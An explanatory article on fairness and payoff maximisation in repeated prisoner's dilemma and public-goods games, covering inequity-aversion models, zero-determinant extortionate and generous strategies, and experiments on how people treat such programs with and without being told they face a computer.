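# Fairness and payoff maximisation in repeated games, between two players and in groups

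## What is the difference between playing for payoff and playing fair?

Game theory is the study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Experimental economists test it by having volunteers play games in a laboratory for money, with each player's earnings depending on what all the players do. In many of these games, each player's interest conflicts with the group's, and in many of them people cooperate even though each could earn more in that round by refusing. One explanation is that cooperating earns players more in the long run. Another is that people will accept lower earnings to get a fair result.

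A player who maximises payoff chooses whatever earns them the most money over the whole game, regardless of what others earn. A player with a fairness motive is willing to earn somewhat less over the whole game to make earnings more equal or to answer unfair treatment. The two motives are hardest to tell apart in a repeated game, in which the same players meet for many rounds and can respond to what each other did, because a payoff maximiser will also give up money in one round to earn more in later ones.

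### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the two-player evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. T (for "temptation") is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R (the "reward") is what each gets from mutual cooperation, P (the "punishment") is what each gets from mutual defection, and S (the "sucker's payoff") goes to someone who cooperates with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. A common choice is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The player's own payoff comes first in each cell:

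| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. So a player who wants money and will play only once should defect whatever the partner does. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

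According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first experiment in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, pointed out that this didn't show what is rational in a single round, because playing a hundred rounds with the same person is a different game.

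### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

How much playing for payoff differs from playing fair depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If they know that round 100 is the last, a payoff maximiser defects in it, because nothing she does there can affect later play. Her choice in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so she defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People mostly ignore it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds.

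The argument starts from a known last round, which an open-ended game does not have. Suppose each round is followed by another with fixed probability δ (delta), and the partner plays Grim, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever. A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The totals are equal at δ = 1/2, and cooperation earns more when δ is higher. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14.

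The partner's welfare is not part of that calculation. The player cooperates because she would lose the partner's future cooperation if she defected. The same reasoning holds against tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), but the threshold rises to 2/3, because a defector can win back the partner's cooperation by taking the sucker's payoff once, and then defect again.

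A real player doesn't know her partner's strategy, so the δ needed to sustain cooperation with Grim is a little higher in practice. If she thinks her partner is equally likely to play Grim or always defect, δ must be at least 0.6 for opening with cooperation to give her the higher expected payoff. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants, to test how well such thresholds predict behaviour. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of participants cooperated in the opening round where selfish players could sustain cooperation, against 14% where they could not. People do respond to the selfish incentive, but about half still opened with defection when cooperation could be sustained.

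### The same conflict in a group

The group counterpart is the linear public-goods game. Each member starts with some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all members, including any who put in nothing.

Suppose four players have 20 units each and the multiplier is 1.6. One unit contributed to the common fund becomes 1.6 units, of which each player receives 0.4. This return to each player from one contributed unit is called the marginal per capita return (MPCR). The contributor loses 0.6 units for every unit she contributes, while the group as a whole gains 0.6 units.

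If all four players contribute everything, the fund is 80, the experimenter increases it to 128, and each player leaves with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the fund of 60 becomes 96 and each player receives 24, so the contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. A lone contributor would end with 8 and the others with 28. More generally, a player loses money by contributing if the MPCR is below 1, but the contribution raises the group's total if the MPCR is above one divided by the number of players.

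When two players must each contribute all or nothing, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) gave each of two players £10 and set the MPCR at 0.7. If both contribute everything, they get £14 each. If neither contributes, they get £10 each. If only one contributes, the free rider gets £17 and the contributor gets £7.

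### What a fairness motive might be

The simplest way to write down a concern for fairness is to look only at who ends up with how much. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a model of inequity aversion, in which a person loses satisfaction when she earns less, or more, than others. (They wrote it for groups of any size; the two-player case is enough here.) If x is the player's own payoff and y is her partner's, her satisfaction is

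U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

In words, a player's utility is her own payoff, minus α times the amount by which she is behind, minus β times the amount by which she is ahead. A payoff maximiser has α = β = 0. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. Someone with β = 1 would throw a dollar away to shrink her lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 who is behind will pay a dollar to reduce the payoff of the player ahead of her by $1.25.

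With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the formula, an inequity-averse player with β above 0.4 prefers to match her partner's move, even in a single round. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 5 − 5β, which is less than 3 when β is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so she defects too.

The model may be too simple to describe individuals. Blanco and colleagues had 72 people play four different games and estimated α and β from two of the games. The estimates predicted the whole sample's behaviour in the other two reasonably well, but they predicted individual behaviour poorly.

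The formula also leaves out how the payoffs came about. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model of reciprocity, people respond to intentions, wanting to be kind to those who mean well by them and to hurt those who mean them harm. *Social Preferences* (Charness and Rabin, 2000) reports simple games that show why this matters. In one, a participant chose between 400 for each player and an alternative that gave the other player 750 and herself 375. About half chose the alternative. In another version, the other player had first turned down 550 each to give her this choice, and only about 10% chose the alternative. Her options had the same payoffs in both cases, so a formula based only on final payoffs cannot account for the drop.

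When the other player had been kind, giving up a chance to take 800 and leave them nothing, 38% of players made the sacrifice, fewer than when the other player had done nothing at all. At least in these games, people withdrew goodwill from unkind players much more readily than they rewarded kind ones.

Reciprocity in this sense resembles tit for tat, since both return good for good and bad for bad, but the motives can differ. In *Why social preferences matter*, reciprocity means responding to friendly or hostile acts even when no material gain can follow, whereas someone who retaliates in a repeated game may do so only to earn more later.

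Because of this overlap, it helps to have a term for the behaviour that leaves the motive open. Conditional cooperation means cooperating more when others cooperate more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured it in the four-player game described above, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so an insincere entry could cost money. The students played only once and knew it. Half of them (22) gave more when the others gave more, though mostly somewhat less than the others' average. Another 13 entered zero in every row, and 6 matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others'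 average rose further.

There was no second round, so the 22 cannot have been contributing to encourage future cooperation. It is less clear which fairness motive they had. Fischbacher and colleagues mention altruism, the "warm glow" of giving, inequity aversion and reciprocity as possibilities. But *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that plain altruism or warm glow would lead a person to contribute the same amount whatever the others gave, which fits badly with a rising schedule. Inequity aversion and reciprocity are consistent with one, and so is ordinary self-interest if the game is repeated.

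### Why cooperation alone does not reveal the motive

In a long repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner who plays tit for tat, a payoff maximiser who thinks ahead cooperates because 3 per round is the best she can do. An inequity-averse player with a high enough β also cooperates, since she gets the same 3 and the two players' payoffs are equal. A player who cares about intentions sees a well-meaning partner and cooperates in return. All three cooperate in every round, so observing more rounds of this play would not help to tell them apart. Economists call this an identification problem.

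A payoff maximiser and an inequity-averse player both defect against a partner who always defects, so their choices against that partner don't distinguish them. Both defect because defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The inequity-averse player also defects because cooperating would leave her 5 behind her partner.

One way to tell the two motives apart is to see how much less people cooperate when there are no future rounds. Reuben and Suetens, in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, had people in an open-ended prisoner's dilemma make one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They concluded that the most common motive for cooperating was strategic. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in their review of these results, stress that few people cooperated in a last round even when they knew the other player was cooperating. They also describe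 a study by Dreber and colleagues in which most participants said they cooperated mainly to earn the most points in the long run.

This is good evidence that self-interest can account for most of the cooperation in a repeated game between equals. But mutual cooperation in such games gives both players the same amount, so a fair-minded player has no reason to act differently from a selfish one. These experiments were not designed to show what a fair-minded player would do if the profitable choice were unfair.

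To tell the two motives apart, an experiment needs a case in which the most profitable choice and the fairest choice differ. In an invented example, a partner cooperates in three rounds out of five as long as the player always cooperates, and never again after she defects. A player who keeps cooperating averages 1.8 per round (three-fifths of 3), while her partner averages 3.8. If she defects for good, both soon earn 1 per round. In a long enough game the payoff maximiser cooperates, since 1.8 beats 1. For an inequity-averse player, cooperation is worth 1.8 − 2α, so if her α is above 0.4 she defects, preferring the equal but much poorer result.

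A human partner can't be relied on to play like this for long, so researchers use computer programs, including "zero-determinant" strategies, which fix a straight-line relation between the two players' earnings. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, set out the logic for an experiment with two sorts of program. Full cooperation earned the human player the most against either sort. Against a "generous" program it was also the fairest choice, but against an "extortionate" one it made the outcome as unequal as possible. A payoff maximiser should therefore learn to cooperate with both, while a player who cares about fairness should learn to cooperate only with the generous one.

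Reciprocity makes such a result harder to interpret. Someone who refuses to cooperate with an extortionate partner may dislike the unequal earnings, or she may be punishing what she sees as greed. Charness and Rabin complain about this ambiguity in the older literature. Rabin had explained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by reciprocity, and Fehr and Schmidt had explained it by inequity aversion, but play in the game was consistent with both explanations. Charness and Rabin call the prisoner's dilemma and public-goods games bad designs for telling one social motive from another. Separating selfishness from some kind of fairness is a more modest aim.

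### Wanting the most money and finding out how to get it

Readers can also misread the evidence by confusing what a player wants with how she learns to get it, as in the phrase "a payoff maximiser should learn to cooperate". A selfish player who does not know her partner's strategy may use payoff-based learning, changing her choices by trial and error according to what they earned her. This can be slow, or stop before she finds the best choice. Learning to cooperate this way is difficult in a prisoner's dilemma because defecting gives a higher payoff straight away, while the benefits of cooperating come later.

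Fehr and Schmidt's model keeps the assumption that people choose rationally but drops the assumption that everyone cares only about money. Learning models of the kind they contrast with their own assume that players are selfish but less than fully rational. Both kinds of model can produce behaviour that fails to maximise earnings.

People can fail to maximise their payoff even when fairness has little to do with it. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had 100 students play 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer program, and told them that it was a program and that it played Grim. The students had little reason to feel altruistic towards the program and no reason to wonder what it would do next. The payoffs put the threshold at δ = 1/2, as with 5, 3, 1 and 0. The students responded to the incentive: opening cooperation rose from 9.5% when the chance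 of another round was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. Yet they opened with cooperation in 48% of games, when the best policy was to do so in a third of them. And 52% of the students at least once went back to cooperating after defecting in the same game, which can only lose money against Grim. Students who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection made that mistake less often.

A person who earns less than she could in a repeated game may be giving up money for fairness, or she may not have worked out how to earn more. If she refuses to cooperate with an extortionate program, it matters a good deal whether she understood that cooperating would earn her more. Comparing her with people who face a generous program helps, because cooperation is the most profitable choice there too, but some doubt remains because this may be easier to discover with one program than with the other.

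## How do people treat a partner who makes cooperation profitable but unequal?

The method for building extortionate and generous programs comes from Press and Dyson's *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). They proved that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the relationship between the two players' average earnings, whatever the other player does. This was surprising because researchers had studied the game for decades and generally assumed that no simple strategy could secure an unfair share.

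### A strategy made of four probabilities

Press and Dyson worked with memory-one strategies, in which a player's chance of cooperating depends only on the outcome of the last round. A round has four possible outcomes, so each strategy consists of four probabilities, plus a rule for the first round. The probabilities are usually listed in the order both cooperated, only the player cooperated, only the partner cooperated, and both defected. Tit for tat is therefore (1, 0, 1, 0), and always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0).

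Press and Dyson proved that a partner facing such a simple rule gains nothing by remembering more rounds than her opponent does. However complicated her strategy is, some memory-one strategy would have given the same average results.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, wrote four programs of this kind for people to play against. The two that differ most are these:

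- The strong extortionate program defects in the first round and then plays (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0).
- The strong generous program cooperates in the first round and then plays (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364).

Both programs resemble tit for tat. The extortionate program always defects after its partner defects. After its partner cooperates, it cooperates 69% of the time if it also cooperated in that round and 54% of the time if it defected. The generous program always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and sometimes after its partner defects.

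### How the program fixes the split

The probabilities look arbitrary, but a short calculation produces them. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection earns each player 1, so call anything above 1 a gain. For each outcome, take the program's gain, subtract three times the partner's gain, and divide by 13. Then add the result to 1 if the program has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected. This gives the strong extortionate program's chance of cooperating in the next round:

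| Last round | Program's gain | Partner's gain | Program's gain − 3 × partner's gain | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/13 = 0.692 |
| Program cooperated, partner defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/13 = 0 |
| Program defected, partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/13 = 0.538 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column, divided by 13, is the difference between the program's chance of cooperating next and what it has just done. Over a long game these differences must nearly cancel out, because the program's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling for ever. So the average of the fourth column must be close to zero, and that can only happen if the program's average gain is three times the partner's. The partner's choices change how often each outcome comes up, but they don't change this result. (Press and Dyson proved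 it by another route, using a determinant from matrix algebra that the strategy makes equal to zero. Hence the name zero-determinant, or ZD, strategy.)

In a game of 60 rounds the cancellation is imperfect, but for this program the expected discrepancy is at most 13/60, or about 0.22, per round, and it can only be in the program's favour.

If H is the human's average payoff and C is the computer program's, the strong extortionate program enforces

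H − 1 = (C − 1)/3

and the strong generous program enforces

3 − H = (3 − C)/3

With the extortionate program, the human's gain over mutual defection is a third of the program's, so in the long run the program never does worse than the human. With the generous program, the human's loss compared with mutual cooperation is a third of the program's, so in the long run the program never does better than the human.

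Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, describe any such line by its baseline payoff and its slope. The baseline payoff is what the strategy would earn against a copy of itself, which is 1 for extortionate strategies and 3 for generous ones. The slope is how much the partner's payoff rises for each unit increase in the strategy's own payoff. Both strong programs have a slope of 1/3. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski also wrote a mild extortionate program, (0.857, 0, 0.786, 0), and a mild generous one, (1, 0.077, 1, 0.154), both with a slope of 2/3.

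Press and Dyson showed that a player can use a ZD strategy to set her partner's average payoff at any value between 1 and 3, although she cannot set her own. She can also choose the ratio between her gain and her partner's, which Press and Dyson call the extortion factor. It is 3 for the strong program and 1.5 for the mild one. A factor of 1 is fair, and tit for tat has that factor. As the factor grows without limit, her best score approaches 4.33, but her partner's best score falls toward 1, which is what he gets by always defecting. An extortioner therefore has to leave her partner some gain, or he has no reason to cooperate.

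### What cooperation earns

If a person cooperates in every round, the strong extortionate program switches to defection with probability 0.308 after cooperating and switches back with probability 0.538 after defecting. In the long run, the switches in each direction must balance, so the program cooperates in 0.538/(0.538 + 0.308), or about 64%, of rounds. The person earns 3 in those rounds and nothing in the others, averaging 1.91. The program earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, averaging 3.73.

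If the person always defects, the program never cooperates and both earn 1.

By the same arithmetic, if someone always cooperates with the strong generous program, both earn 3 per round. If someone always defects, the program still cooperates in about 31% of rounds, so the defector averages 2.23 and the program 0.69.

| Program | Human always cooperates (human, program) | Human always defects (human, program) | Human's gain from cooperating |
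|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortionate | 1.91, 3.73 | 1, 1 | 0.91 |
| Mild extortionate | 2.54, 3.31 | 1, 1 | 1.54 |
| Mild generous | 3, 3 | 1.57, 0.86 | 1.43 |
| Strong generous | 3, 3 | 2.23, 0.69 | 0.77 |

The last column shows that a payoff maximiser should cooperate with all four programs. Someone who cares only about equal earnings should defect against the extortionate ones, where the only equal result is 1 each. In each pair, the financial incentive to cooperate is slightly larger with the extortionate program (0.91 against 0.77 for the strong programs, 1.54 against 1.43 for the mild ones). So if people cooperate less with the extortionate programs, smaller rewards for cooperating cannot explain the difference.

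### How much dislike of inequality it takes to refuse

Few people care about equality alone, and the inequity-aversion model of Fehr and Schmidt allows for a mixture of motives. In that model a person loses α for each unit by which she is behind her partner. Suppose she applies it to average earnings over the whole game, and that by cooperating she gains g over the mutual-defection payoff of 1. The strong extortionate program then gains 3g, which leaves her 2g behind. Her satisfaction is

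U = 1 + g − 2αg = 1 + g(1 − 2α)

This rises with g only if α is below 1/2. If α is above 1/2, each step towards cooperation makes her feel worse, so her best choice is to defect throughout.

The mild extortionate program gains 1.5g when she gains g, so she is 0.5g behind. Her satisfaction is then 1 + g(1 − α/2), and the threshold rises to α = 2. If α = 1, full cooperation with the strong program is worth 1.91 − 1.82 = 0.09 to her, much less than the 1 she gets from mutual defection. Full cooperation with the mild program is worth 2.54 − 0.77 = 1.77, so she should cooperate.

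Every type of player in the model should cooperate fully with the generous programs. A person who defects against one earns less than 3 and also gets ahead of the program, and an inequity-averse player dislikes being ahead or at best doesn't mind it.

These predictions apply to a player who has worked out what her partner is doing. The formula is a straight line in g, so she should cooperate either in every round or in none.

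### Sixty people and four programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski ran their experiment in November and December 2013 with 60 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. The six volunteers in each session sat behind opaque partitions, played under pseudonyms and could not talk to each other. Each played 60 rounds against one of the four programs, chosen at random. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing (5, 3, 1 and 0 in units of ten cents). Everyone also received €10 for turning up.

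The instructions did not mention that the opponent was a computer, but they also did not describe it as another volunteer. According to McAvoy and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, participants learned only that they would interact with an opponent for many rounds, not how many. A student who sees five other students sit down at computers will probably assume that she is playing one of them, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

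The table gives average earnings per round from Hilbe and colleagues, and the cooperation rates for the separate programs from the reanalysis:

| Program | Participants | Human cooperation | Human earnings | Program's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortionate | 16 | 29.6% | €0.128 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortionate | 14 | 39.5% | €0.165 | €0.208 |
| Mild generous | 14 | 64.8% | €0.260 | €0.235 |
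| Strong generous | 16 | 70.3% | €0.280 | €0.237 |

People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds when playing against either of the two extortionate programs, and in 67.7% when playing against either of the two generous ones. With 30 people in each group, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (P < 0.001).

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as they are mathematically guaranteed to. But they earned much less than they would have from people who maximised their own payoff. The strong extortionate program averaged €0.19 a round, compared with about €0.37 if its partner had cooperated fully. The generous programs, which can never out-earn a partner in the long run, earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because so many of the students refused to cooperate fully with extortion.

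### The gap opened early and stayed

Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it went from 30.3% to 39.7%, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. If participants were payoff maximisers who needed time to find the best choice, we would expect cooperation to rise with both kinds of program.

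McAvoy and colleagues looked more closely at the two strong programs, where the conflict between money and equality is sharpest. A separate group of 16 students played each program, and both groups cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, students cooperated 85.4% of the time with the strong generous program and 33.3% with the strong extortionate one. Each figure comes from just 48 choices, but the rise with the generous program is statistically significant (P = 0.003).

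The groups were equally cooperative at the start and diverged during play. This makes it unlikely that chance put the more cooperative students with the generous program, which would otherwise be a real worry with groups this small.

Individuals varied widely around these averages. In the last ten rounds, fewer than 14% of the people facing an extortionate program cooperated every time, and a third never cooperated. Among those facing a generous program, more than 63% cooperated every time, and one person out of 30 never did. The people who never cooperated with an extortioner behaved as the inequity-aversion model predicts for anyone with a high enough α. But about half the people facing extortionate programs cooperated in only some of those rounds, which the model doesn't predict for anyone who understands the game. They may still have been experimenting, or responding to their partner's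 last move instead of thinking about total earnings.

There is some support for the second possibility. Across the whole experiment, participants cooperated 81.1% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. By the same kind of arithmetic as before, someone who cooperated at these rates, regardless of who was ahead, would cooperate in about 33% of rounds with the strong extortionate program and about 65% with the strong generous one. This is close to what people did. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the two percentages mix people from all four treatments and a fixed rule cannot explain why cooperation with the generous programs kept rising. Still, it shows that ordinary conditional cooperation, whatever its motive, can produce a large gap.

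### What it cost to refuse

People who refuse to cooperate with an extortioner lose money, but the extortioner loses more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski estimated from participants' actual earnings that someone who cooperated ten percentage points less often with the strong extortionate program lost €0.011 a round and reduced the program's earnings by €0.029. The program therefore lost about €2.60 for each euro the participant gave up. In a very long game, the linear relation that the program enforces between the two players' payoffs implies a ratio of 3. Experiments in which people can pay to punish each other openly often use a similar ratio, and Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski describe the refusal to cooperate as an implicit form of costly punishment.

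The sums at stake over 60 rounds were modest but not trivial for a student. Someone who always cooperated with the strong extortionate program could expect to earn about €11.20 from the game, on top of the €10 for turning up, compared with €6 for someone who never cooperated. The participants averaged €7.65.

This would be hard to show with two human players, because an observer who doesn't know the partner's strategy can't tell whether refusing to cooperate lowers a player's payoff. Here the researchers had written the partner's strategy, so they knew that refusing did.

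Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski acknowledge that the programs' random element made them hard to predict and that people may not have had time to learn that full cooperation paid best. They reply that the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives, yet people learned to cooperate with them. That is a fair reply, but the two kinds of program do not give a beginner the same chances to learn. When both players are defecting, the strong generous program starts cooperating again without prompting about a third of the time, while the extortionate programs never do. To find out that cooperation pays with the strong extortionate program, a person has to cooperate alone and earn nothing in that round, and the program then cooperates in reply only 54% of the time.

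### What the participants felt and said

More than half of the participants wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that concerns about equality had affected their decisions. This fits the fairness explanation, but it is weak evidence on its own. The figure includes people who faced generous programs as well as those who faced extortionate ones, and people may give a respectable reason for a choice made out of confusion or annoyance.

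In the Max Planck Society's press statement about the experiment, *Extortioners are only temporarily successful* (2014), Milinski said that many participants came out extremely frustrated and had developed "real feelings of hatred towards their unknown opponent". Someone who was merely confused about the payoffs probably wouldn't hate her partner. Hatred also sounds more like a response to a person who has behaved badly than a dislike of unequal payoffs, which makes it closer to reciprocity than to inequity aversion.

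Average cooperation with the extortionate programs was low from the first ten rounds and ended slightly higher than it began. This doesn't fit the same statement's description of people who are drawn into cooperating, notice after a while that the other player is acting in bad faith, and then stop. *Extortion* (Milinski, 2021) gives a similar account, in which participants gave in for the first half of the game and punished the extortioner later. Some individuals may well have done this, but most did not withdraw their cooperation late in the game, because they had never offered much of it.

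A self-interested person might also refuse to cooperate for a while in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If an extortioner can change her strategy, her partner may do well to hold out until she offers him more. If her strategy is fixed, holding out only costs him money. The programs in this experiment could not change their strategies, but the participants did not know this, so some of their refusals may have been attempts at bargaining.

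Telling people that their partner is a computer should remove most of that hope and most of the hatred. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that people who knew this, and who played for long enough, ended up cooperating at similar rates with extortionate and generous programs.

### Why the mild programs made less difference

The gap in cooperation was about 41 percentage points with the strong programs (29.6% against 70.3%) and about 25 points with the mild ones (39.5% against 64.8%). McAvoy and colleagues take the smaller gap as further support for a fairness motive, since fairness and payoff maximisation conflict less when the extortion is mild.

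The payoffs support this. With the strong extortionate program, a person who insists on equality gives up 0.91 a round to avoid being 1.82 behind. With the mild one, she gives up 1.54 to avoid being 0.77 behind. Equality under the mild program requires giving up more and removes less inequality, so more people should accept being behind. The thresholds of 1/2 and 2 reflect the same difference, since anyone whose α lies between them should refuse the strong program and cooperate with the mild one.

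One reason to be careful with this argument is that the groups were small. With 14 people facing each mild program, the 25-point gap just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.063), while the gap for the strong programs is well within it (P = 0.005). This does not establish that the two gaps differ. A few students behaving differently could have made the gaps look more or less alike.

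The other is that the two mild programs differ less from each other than the two strong ones do, in their behaviour as well as in the split they enforce. The mild extortionate program answers cooperation with cooperation about 80 to 85% of the time, and the mild generous program always does. After a defection, the mild generous program cooperates at most 15% of the time, and the mild extortionate program never does. Both are close to tit for tat. A person who responded only to her partner's last move would therefore treat the two mild programs more alike than the two strong ones, even if she didn't know who was earning more.

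Inequity aversion also doesn't easily explain the low cooperation with the mild extortionate program. According to the model, only someone with α above 2 should refuse to cooperate with it. Such a person would give up €1 to reduce a richer partner's earnings by €1.50. That probably doesn't describe most of the 14 students, yet together they cooperated in fewer than 40% of rounds. Slow learning probably explains some of the shortfall, because people cooperated in only about two-thirds of rounds even with the generous programs, where every motive in the model favours full cooperation. The rest may be a response to how the partner behaved, which the model leaves out. So the experiment is better evidence that something besides payoff affects people's choices than that this model describes it correctly.

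### When the extortioner is a person

Human players, unlike a fixed program, can change their strategy, and some of them also extort their partners. Milinski reviews an experiment in which pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When neither player had a special incentive, the players who were behind tended to use generous strategies, letting their partners do better until both were cooperating. In other pairs, the experimenters publicly promised one randomly chosen player a bonus if she came out ahead. These players often turned to extortion. Their partners resisted, but in all but one group, the player promised the bonus became less likely to return cooperation as the game went on, and the partners ended up giving in.

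Unequal power has a similar effect. In the experiment reported in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others at the same time. In one version, she could replace one of them every ten rounds with a third person who had been sitting out and earning nothing. The researchers counted a player as extortionate if she cooperated clearly less than her partners but still made cooperation profitable for them. Only one participant met this description without the power to replace people, compared with almost half of those who had it. The extortionate players with this power earned more than those who did not extort.

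The partners in that version did cooperate with their extortioners, but this doesn't necessarily mean they cared less about fairness than the students in Kiel and Hamburg, because refusing was much more expensive for them. A partner who cooperated half the time or less was more likely to lose her place, which meant earning nothing for the next ten rounds. Someone who would give up a few euros to avoid an unfair split may still accept one when the alternative is to be shut out of the game.

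## What changes when people know the partner is a computer?

The students in Kiel and Hamburg who refused to cooperate with extortionate programs probably thought they were refusing another student. If they refused in order to get a fair split with that student, or to punish him for being greedy, they should have less reason to refuse a program. Experimenters can test this by telling participants before play that their partner is a program (disclosure). The payoffs stay the same, so any change in behaviour has to come from what people believe about the partner.

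### Extortion by a known program

The main experiment of this kind is *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. They had 256 students at Zhejiang University in China play against either the strong extortionate or the strong generous program from the German experiment, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Half the games lasted 60 rounds and half lasted 500. For each length, the researchers told half the students that their partner was a program. Each of the eight combinations of program, length and disclosure had 32 students.

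The experimenters told some students they would play "a fixed computer program" and the rest that they would play "a fixed opponent". Everyone knew that after the first 60 or 500 rounds, each further round had a 10% chance of being the last. The students sat alone in small rooms, with pen and paper to track choices and scores.

In the long games with disclosure, students cooperated in 68.4% of rounds with the extortionate program and 64.5% with the generous one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.591). The extortionate program earned 2.94 a round and the generous one 2.26. Each program enforces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, so the students must have averaged about 1.65 a round with the extortionate program and 2.75 with the generous one. Students facing the extortionate program therefore cooperated about as often as those facing the generous one,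 even though they earned about 1.3 a round less than their partner and the other students earned more than theirs.

Participants' cooperation also rose between the first hundred rounds and the last hundred, from 56.3% to 75.7% with the extortionate program and from 51.3% to 71.6% with the generous one. We would expect this from payoff maximisers who need time to find the best choice, and it did not happen with extortionate programs in the German experiment. In the last 60 rounds the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation.

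The other three pairs of groups came out differently:

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | More cooperation with the generous program, which also earned more | More cooperation with the generous program, which also earned more |
| **Disclosure** | More cooperation with the generous program, but the two programs earned about the same | Similar cooperation with both programs, and the extortionate one earned 30% more |

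McAvoy and colleagues cite this experiment for the claim that the difference between the two programs "disappears altogether" once people know that they face a computer. That is true only of the 500-round games. They reanalysed data from 60-round games, and in 60-round games with disclosure people still cooperated significantly more with the generous program. This is easy to miss because the two programs earned about the same there. But the extortionate program earns more from any given amount of cooperation, so about equal earnings mean that people cooperated less with it.

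The gap in cooperation closed only when students were told their partner was a computer and also played a long game. Without that disclosure, students who played 500 rounds against the extortionate program became less cooperative as the game went on, while those who played the generous program became more cooperative.

Students may still have had a modest preference for the generous program, even though the difference was not significant. With 32 students in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from 10 points more cooperation with the generous program to 18 points more with the extortionate one, which is well short of the 41-point gap in the German experiment.

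The gap may also have narrowed partly because cooperation with the generous program fell. In Germany, students who weren't told that their partner was a program cooperated with the strong generous program in 70.3% of their 60 rounds. In China, students who were told cooperated with the generous program in about half of the first 100 rounds. The comparison is rough because the students were in different countries. But if people are more willing to take advantage of a generous machine than of a generous person, disclosure would shrink the gap without making anyone more willing to tolerate extortion. This can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation with the extortionate program rose over time only in the long games with disclosure.

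The experiment may have understated the effect of disclosure. All the students had first practised a different game against a computer, so some of those who then met "a fixed opponent" may have guessed that it was a computer too. That would have made the two sets of students more alike.

### What else the disclosure changed

McAvoy and colleagues take the result as support for a fairness motive, since they expect people not to care about fairness towards a machine. This reading is reasonable, but students who learn that their partner is a fixed program learn several things at once, and some of them would matter even to someone with no interest in fairness.

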